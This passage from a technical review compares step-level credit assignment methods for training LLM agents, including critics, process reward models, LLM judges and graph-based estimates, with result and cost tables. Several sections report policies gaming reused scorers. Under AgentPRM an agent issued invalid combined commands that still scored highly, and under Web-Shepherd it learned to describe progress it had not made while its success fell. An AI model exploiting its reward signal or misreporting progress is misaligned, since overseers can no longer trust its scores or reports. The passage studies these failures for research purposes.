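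The nine points these checks use in a solution of thousands of tokens are too far apart to test the difference between neighbouring tokens, so the checks do not establish that the critic can value single tokens. The critic does output a value at every token, and in four published examples the value changes right where the model makes or corrects a mistake.

Training is a more demanding test. With λ = 0, PPO credits each token only with the change in predicted value across it, so an inaccurate critic should seriously harm training. With λ = 0.99, the credit depends mostly on the outcome. Manvi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 attempts with each method.

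| Accuracy | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 45.6% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 58.1% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| PPO, critic with other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 57.4% | 79.8% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 47.8% | 71.5% |
| PPO, critic with other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

The new critic made little difference when credit depended mostly on the outcome, but a large one when credit depended on the critic alone. This is strong evidence that changes in its value estimates are informative, at least when summed over many tokens.

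The comparison with GRPO is not entirely fair, even though both methods used the same number of training attempts. The critic had already learned from a large stored dataset with 32 attempts per problem, which GRPO did not use, and it read other attempts at each problem when computing the credit. A developer who already has many stored attempts could benefit from this method, but the experiment does not show that it beats GRPO when both start without stored attempts.

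Manvi and colleagues trained the critic once and then kept it fixed, so they did not test whether it stays accurate as the policy changes. Long agent tasks would also be hard to fit in context, since 32 attempts at 131,000 tokens each would take about 4.2 million tokens. Summarizing the attempts might make this feasible but could leave out the details that distinguish a good step from a bad one.

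### Asking a general-purpose model about each step

A judge can also assess steps without predicting any policy's success. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model reads a finished web task and scores each action from −3 to +3, based on the action's usefulness and the model's confidence. Scoring every step of every attempt this way can be slow and expensive.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a cheaper kind of judge. Jev 1.13, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities and writes no text. Their method, DM-PRM, adds three steps to ordinary training:

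1. After each attempt, the trainer sends Jev the task and a log of actions and results. The log's last line gives the outcome.
2. For each step, Jev returns the probability p that the step made progress toward completing the task.
3. The trainer standardizes p among all steps from the eight attempts at the task, c = (p − mean) / max(std, 0.1), and adds w·c to the step's usual advantage.

The weight w is 1 on ALFWorld. The method works with any algorithm that computes an advantage, and Fan and colleagues added it to GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 150 iterations and tested it on ALFWorld, both in rooms from training and in new ones.

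| Success rate | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO are far too large to be due to chance. The gains over methods that already credit steps are smaller. On WebShop, they are within the variation between runs, which was 7.6 points for GiGPO alone. GraphGPO had only one run on ALFWorld.

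DM-PRM is especially useful early in training. In the first iteration, all eight attempts failed for 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks, so outcome-based methods had almost no differences in outcome to learn from. Jev still gave high scores to steps such as reaching a new place or picking up a needed object. On ALFWorld, GRPO with DM-PRM reached 80% success after 70 iterations, while GiGPO needed 120.

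Scoring cost $0.039 per thousand steps, or about $19 for a whole ALFWorld run, and took less than 2% of the training time. The runs finished sooner than GRPO's because the agents completed tasks in fewer steps. On four benchmarks for locating errors, judging with Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10.70 to $27.20 per thousand tasks, compared with $0.06 to $0.73 for Jev. Fan and colleagues compare only cost and speed there, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using the cheaper judge.

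### Has credit assignment been solved?

The title of Fan and colleagues' paper claims much more than two simulated environments and one small policy can show. ALFWorld attempts lasted at most 50 steps and WebShop attempts at most 15. In both environments, a reader can usually tell from a short text log whether a step was useful. Judging a step is much harder when an agent edits a large program and the effect of a change appears only many steps later.

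The method also needs more adaptation than the phrase "general-purpose" suggests. The ALFWorld question describes what counts as progress, such as opening a place the agent has not searched yet. The WebShop question is longer, and Fan and colleagues chose its wording from four candidates using steps they had labelled as right or wrong. They also wrote code that marks clicks that have no effect.

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour from good scores if the trainer compares the wrong steps. On WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases averaged a score of 0.08, while searches averaged 0.46. With the standard rule, the agent learned to search more and buy less. Within three iterations of a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts. Fan and colleagues therefore compare WebShop steps only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases,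 and reduce w to 0.3.

These scores do not cancel out when the agent returns to an earlier state, as changes in the state's value would, so the agent could in principle collect credit without completing the task. The instruction to reject repeated steps is meant to prevent this. When the trainer used a simple rule instead, crediting every valid action that had an effect and was not a repeat, the agent learned to look around and examine things. After 60 iterations it succeeded in 11% of games in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for GRPO alone and 72% for GRPO with DM-PRM. Jev's judgement therefore contributed much more than just filtering out useless actions.

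Fan and colleagues also found that 91% of WebShop test tasks appear in training when researchers use the GiGPO team's popular training software, because it shuffles the tasks differently for training and testing. They believe published results from this software share the problem. On tasks kept out of training, DM-PRM still led GRPO by 77.0% to 69.2%, in one run each.

### Judging agents that use a computer

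Judging from screenshots is slower and less reliable than judging from text logs. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on attempts at 10,905 tasks across web, desktop and phone applications. The judge first describes each action and how the screen changed. It then queries individual screenshots for evidence, scores the whole attempt, and assigns each step to one of nine classes, such as "milestone" or "wrong action".

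The judge can describe each step while the agent is still working, because the description doesn't depend on later steps. This cut the overhead, mostly time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction, out of a total of 48.8 seconds. On 43 test cases, OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.5, cost about a hundred times as much as SeekJudge.

Wan and colleagues trained two policies on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop applications. Across three groups of tasks, the success rate averaged 3.3 points higher for policies trained with SeekJudge than for those trained with the benchmark's programmed checks. The standard error was 1.15 points, so the difference is probably real. SeekJudge was also fairly resistant to reward hacking. Over 75 training steps with one of the policies, the share of attempts it accepted rose by 13.7 points, while the share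 that passed the programmed checks rose by 9.5. With an earlier judge, CUAJudge, the share accepted rose by 30.1 points and the share that passed the checks by only 5.1.

In these runs, the trainer averaged the step scores, added the average to the attempt's score, and gave every step the same GRPO credit. In one test with tasks in Impress, a presentation editor, this raised success from 33.6% to 38.8%. Wan and colleagues then gave each step its own score as well. The table shows how that changed test success, in percentage points.

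| Policy | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

The average change is slightly negative, and the largest gain and the largest loss were on the same group of only 12 test tasks. Inaccurate labels are one likely reason. On a benchmark with human labels for 5,634 steps, only 44.5% of the steps that SeekJudge marked as errors were errors, and it found 33.1% of all errors. Averaging over an attempt reduces the effect of such mistakes, but crediting each step separately passes them to the policy. The trainer also compared all kinds of steps with one another, and the same choice caused the WebShop agent to learn to stop buying.

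## How trained scorers and cheaper estimates compare

Few experiments test a trained scorer and a cheaper estimate in the same set-up. The most direct ones are in the appendices of the RewardFlow paper, where the cheaper estimate clearly does better. But those tests used existing scorers without updating them, so they are evidence against reusing a scorer, not against training one for the task. Nobody seems to have compared a scorer that is updated as the policy changes with a cheaper step-level estimate at equal compute. For now, the choice depends mostly on which methods the environment allows and whether the scorer will still be useful after training.

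### Borrowed scorers on ALFWorld and WebShop

Feng, Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld for 100 iterations with step scores from three existing models. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model they prompted to act as a judge. The others were ArmoRM-8B, a reward model for chat responses, and Selene-8B, a general-purpose evaluator of other models' text. The trainer compared the scores of actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does with returns, and added the result to the GRPO score.

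| Source of step-level credit | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | 50.0% |
| Selene-8B, the best of the three scorers | 48.4% |
| GiGPO | 50.8% |
| RewardFlow | 62.8% |

The gap between Selene-8B and GRPO alone is two of 128 test tasks, so the scorer made no measurable difference. None of the three scorers had trained on ALFWorld, and the trainer did not update them as the policy changed. GiGPO didn't help in runs this short either, but it clearly beats GRPO in longer ones, so the scorers might also have done better with more training.

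A general-purpose scorer can work on ALFWorld without training on the task, as the commercial judge Jev did in DM-PRM. But Jev received each attempt's outcome and a description of what counts as progress. The trainer also compared all the steps from the eight attempts, so a step could get credit even if no other attempt reached the same state. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

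Feng, Han and colleagues also tested two scorers built for agents. The first was the PRM that Choudhury released with AgentPRM, which they used to score the steps of a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy during training on ALFWorld. They stopped the run after about 57 iterations and examined four attempts by the model saved at iteration 50. All four failed, and all 100 actions were inadmissible, often because the agent had combined several commands into one. The PRM still gave these actions an average raw score of 97.8. On the same 100 states, the policy released with AgentPRM chose only admissible actions, and the PRM gave them an average of 0.19. When trained with RewardFlow's rewards, the same Qwen model made no invalid actions at iteration 50 and succeeded 44.5% of the time.

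AgentPRM's own training converts the raw score into a number between 0 and 1, so 0.19 becomes about 0.55 and 97.8 becomes almost 1. Using the converted score would have removed most of the incentive to keep raising the score, but the inadmissible actions would still have ranked first.

In the second test, Web-Shepherd scored a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy's steps on WebShop for 100 iterations. Between the first ten iterations and the last ten, the average score it gave rose from 0.19 to 0.91, while task success fell from 3.89% (about 50 of 1,280 attempts) to 0.56% (about 7), a drop too large to be chance. In the paper's main experiments, GRPO alone reached about 45% success with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

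The adapters, the code that connected each scorer to the new policy, probably caused much of this. AgentPRM's adapter checked the format of a response but not whether the action was on the allowed list, which would have been easy to check. Web-Shepherd's adapter supplied the agent's past thoughts and actions but not the pages it had seen, so when the agent learned to describe progress it had not made, the scorer could not check the description against those pages. Each test was also a single run. More careful adapters might have avoided both failures, but anyone who reuses a scorer has to write an adapter, and training will tend to produce a policy that exploits any gaps in it. The PRM's scores looked excellent in both tests, so the problem showed only in the success rate.

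### Why a low error is not enough

A scorer can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this through regret, which is how much worse the trained policy is than the best possible one. A sufficiently small error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model has that error and still allows high regret. The paper finds that similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

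Suppose a PRM learns from 10,000 actions, and in 100 of them the agent wrote two commands at once, which always fails. The PRM predicts 1 instead of 0 for these 100 actions and is right about all the others. Its average error is 0.01, yet a policy that maximizes the PRM's score will write two commands every time and never succeed. The released AgentPRM may have failed in a similar way, since its training attempts came from a policy that had first learned to imitate valid solutions.

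Retraining the PRM corrects this kind of error because the new attempts contain many examples of the action that used to be rare. GiGPO and RewardFlow avoid the error by computing credit from the outcomes of each new batch, so they can't keep rewarding an action that always leads to failure. However, neither method gives any signal once every attempt fails.

### Why published scores cannot be lined up

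AgentPRM (Choudhury) and RewardFlow both trained 3-billion-parameter models on ALFWorld, but their published results are hard to compare directly because the experiments differed in the ways shown in the table. The success rates are for games not used in training.

| | AgentPRM (Choudhury) | RewardFlow, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.2, after imitating solutions | Qwen2.5, no task-specific training |
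| Success before training | 64.9% | 8.9% |
| Training attempts | 30,000 | 12,800 |
| Step limit per attempt | 30 | 25 |
| Environment steps | about 415,000 | at most 320,000 |
| Success after training | 88.1% | 55.5% |

AgentPRM's final score is 33 points higher, but RewardFlow's improvement is 23 points larger. Neither comparison is strong evidence of a PRM's value, because AgentPRM started from a model that could already solve most games, which makes further success easier to find but leaves less room to improve. RewardFlow's score rose from 13.5% to 75.5% on familiar types of game. The estimate of AgentPRM's environment steps is based on the assumption that training games took as long as test games, and one of the paper's tables suggests that AgentPRM may have used several times as many attempts.

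The same algorithm gets very different scores in different papers. With Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop, GRPO reached 65.1% in the revised RewardFlow paper, 66.1% in the GiGPO paper, 75.4% in the GraphHCA paper and 80.1% in the iStar paper. This 15-point range is larger than most differences between methods. GiGPO's lead over GRPO varies less across these papers, from 4 to 9 points, so comparisons within a paper are more reliable. Zhang, whose survey records whether papers give competing methods equal budgets, also declines to combine the papers' results into a ranking.

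The WebShop experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to the missing trial. It trained three kinds of scorer alongside a 7-billion-parameter policy. PPO, which trains a critic, reached 78.2%, slightly below GRPO, which trains no second model. PRIME scored between GRPO and GiGPO, and iStar scored highest. Updating a scorer along with the policy is therefore not enough to make the scorer worthwhile.

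The experiment also doesn't appear to give iStar and GiGPO equal compute. If iStar's PRM processes and trains on every attempt, it uses about as much compute as PPO's critic, which raises the compute per attempt to 1.8 times GRPO's. With the same compute, GiGPO could have trained on up to 1.8 times as many attempts. The real ratio is probably lower, because much of the training time goes into generating text and waiting for the environment.

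Other experiments controlled for compute but were narrower in scope. POISE and PPO performed about equally well with equal computing budgets, but POISE's probe does not credit individual steps. The Android Coach experiments equalized training time, but the PRM was fixed, and Gan and colleagues did not compare it with a step-level estimate that requires less compute. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in less time, but only on mathematics.

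### What each method costs and requires

The table lists what each method adds to ordinary training on final outcomes. Sizes are for the largest policies in the main tests, and "B" means billion parameters.

| Method | Extra model to train | Extra environment steps | Extra model calls | What must be available | Use at run time | Largest policy | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM (Choudhury) | PRM, retrained each round | None for labels | PRM ranks responses | Outcome reward | Chooses actions | 3B | Policy exploits the PRM between rounds |
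| AgentPRM (Xi et al.) | PRM | 16 attempts per task | PRM helps compute labels | Outcome reward, predictable environment | Chooses actions or attempts | 8B | Credits luck to the next action |
| GiGPO | None | None | None | Recurring states | No | 7B | Penalizes good steps before a later mistake |
| RewardFlow | None | None | None | Recurring states, a success | No | 7B | Overrates states after a lucky success |
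| GraphHCA | None | None | None | Recurring states, a success | No | 7B | Inexact in random environments |
| VinePPO | None | Nine rollouts per step | Only the rollouts | Resets | No | 7B, mathematics | Cost grows with the square of length |
| PROVER | None | 16 rollouts per tested segment | Judge picks the segment | Resets, a success | No | 4B | No extra penalty for mistakes in failed attempts |
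| POISE | Small regression | None | None | Activations, two responses | Not tested | 7B, reasoning | Same credit for every step |
| FACTOR | Small value head | Four rollouts from each of two states | Only the rollouts | Resets | Not tested | 7B | Cannot train on live websites |
| iStar | PRM, updated each iteration | None | One PRM pass per attempt | Successes and failures | Not tested | 7B | Sensitive to the weight of step scores |
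| Progress advantage | None | None | One pass through each of two models | Two checkpoints | Chooses attempts | 9B | Weak with the wrong reference |
| TRACE | None | None | One pass through a frozen model | Short known answer | No | 30B | May credit pages that only mention the answer |
| HCAPO | None | None | One pass with the outcome shown | A success | No | 7B | Can overcredit predictable actions |
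| GenAC | Critic that writes reasoning | None | About 300 tokens per segment | Outcome reward | Not tested | 8B, mathematics | Penalizes good steps before a later mistake |
| DM-PRM | None | None | Judge scores every step | Readable log, task-specific question | Not tested | 1.5B | Agent learned to stop buying |

Most methods that avoid training a second model depend on some special condition. The most restrictive is the ability to reset the environment to an earlier state. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, a 2026 robotics paper, rules out methods that need many rollouts from each state, because a robot cannot return to an earlier state at will.

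Recurring states are easier to find, but a match can mislead if the agents have completed different amounts of the task, as *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) also points out.

A PRM trained on whole attempts needs only a way to run the agent and check the result, so it can be used in more places. Sometimes a developer can choose between training a network and running rollouts. One method for mathematics adds a step's "progress" to the outcome reward, meaning the change in the chance that a separate policy would succeed. Its inventors trained a network to predict that chance, whereas *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) estimated it with rollouts because that was simpler. Rollouts were practical because restarting a written solution takes only its text.

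GiGPO and the graph methods are sensible first choices for a simulator where states recur, since they add at most a few seconds per iteration. On a live website with open-ended tasks, recurring states are rare and resets are usually impossible, so the main options are a PRM, iStar or a judge, plus TRACE if the answer is short and known.

### When a trained scorer pays for itself

GiGPO's groups and RewardFlow's graphs describe one batch of attempts, so they have no use after training ends. A PRM can still be used to choose the agent's actions, so attempts saved later can offset those used to train it. Suppose a PRM takes 30,000 attempts to train. If it lets an agent reach the same success rate by choosing among 8 attempts per task instead of 64 with a simpler scorer, it saves 56 attempts per task and offsets its training after about 540 tasks. If it saves only one attempt per task, that takes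 30,000 tasks.

The saving depends on which agent uses the PRM. A policy trained with the PRM has already learned most of what it can from it, and the gain from choosing among responses shrank in the later rounds of Choudhury's training. The benefit can be larger for an agent that its user cannot train, such as the GPT-4o-mini agent that Web-Shepherd guided.

A poor scorer can also do harm at run time. Xi and colleagues used several scorers to guide a 0.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop. Without search, the agent succeeded 30.5% of the time. AgentPRM raised this to 62.5% in the largest search. With an outcome reward model, the success rate fell to 19.5% in the smallest search and to 8.0% in the largest.

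Reusing a PRM to train another policy is riskier than using it to choose actions, because training moves the policy toward the scorer's errors. The two transfer tests by Feng, Han and colleagues are examples. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, reports the same problem in small grid-like environments and simulated control tasks, where a learned reward can work for the policy that trained alongside it and then fail when a new policy learns from it from scratch. Developers should therefore budget for new attempts and retraining with each new policy, which removes much of the saving from reuse.

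Cheaper alternatives also make it harder for a PRM to recover its cost. If collecting data for a PRM costs $10,000, a PRM that was free to run would have to replace Jev on about 256 million steps to save that much. A custom PRM would need to offer better scores or privacy to justify its cost. Progress advantage, which needs no training, did about as well as a trained AgentPRM at choosing among WebShop attempts.

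PRMs may also become cheaper to train. Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on 3,200 outcome labels, and it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels in the Qwen team's tests. But it takes more computation to run because it writes out its reasoning, and ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, not their value.

A trained scorer might be more valuable for an agent that keeps learning after release. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that get one live attempt at each task and one response from the user. GRPO, GiGPO and RewardFlow all need several attempts at the same task, while a critic or PRM can score a single one. But Tan, Li and colleagues consider a learned value model a burden for small, locally run assistants, because it needs its own initial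 training and careful settings. Instead, they save a snapshot of each task, run further attempts in isolated copies, and have the model grade them, guided by the user's feedback. This avoids training a scorer, but the system must be able to copy the workspace, and training depends on the model's own grades.

### Longer tasks and larger policies

Longer tasks affect the methods in different ways:

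- **Rollouts from every step.** The number of extra environment steps quadruples when a task doubles in length. With PROVER, which tests one segment, it only doubles.
- **State matching.** The computing cost stays small, but the credit can become sparse, as it already is in search.
- **Passes through a second model.** iStar, TRACE and progress advantage read each attempt once, so their cost grows roughly in line with its length.
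- **Judges.** A judge that receives the whole log once is similar. If it rereads the history at every turn, the software-engineering attempt with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens becomes about 4.3 million tokens of input, although storing earlier computations can avoid much of the repetition.

A PRM's labels also get worse in longer tasks. With the settings of AgentPRM (Xi et al.), the outcome has a weight of only 8% in the label for a step 50 turns before the end, and the rest comes from the PRM's own predictions. Choudhury's labels use the outcome directly, which avoids bias from those predictions, but they are noisier in longer tasks because more unrelated decisions come between a step and the result. Either way, the PRM probably needs more attempts to learn equally good values.

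Larger policies mainly increase the resources needed for a second model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a PRM as large as the policy adds 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter policy and about 1.1 TB for a 70-billion-parameter one. A frozen copy, as in TRACE, adds about 14 GB and 140 GB respectively. A developer can keep the PRM small, but a weak scorer may not be able to judge a much stronger policy. Math-Shepherd suggests its own scorer had this problem. GiGPO's comparison of stored returns takes the same time regardless of policy size, so its share of the total time should shrink as the policy grows.

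It is less clear how much credit for individual steps helps a larger policy. In the revised RewardFlow paper, RewardFlow's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld fell from 12.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 10.9 with the 3-billion one and 3.9 with the 7-billion one. On Sokoban, the lead was almost 30 points with both the 3-billion and the 7-billion model. This may be because the 7-billion model already scored 80.7% on ALFWorld with GiGPO, but only 37.8% on Sokoban. If so, the difficulty of the task for a given policy matters more than the policy's size, and a large model could still benefit a great deal on tasks it usually fails.
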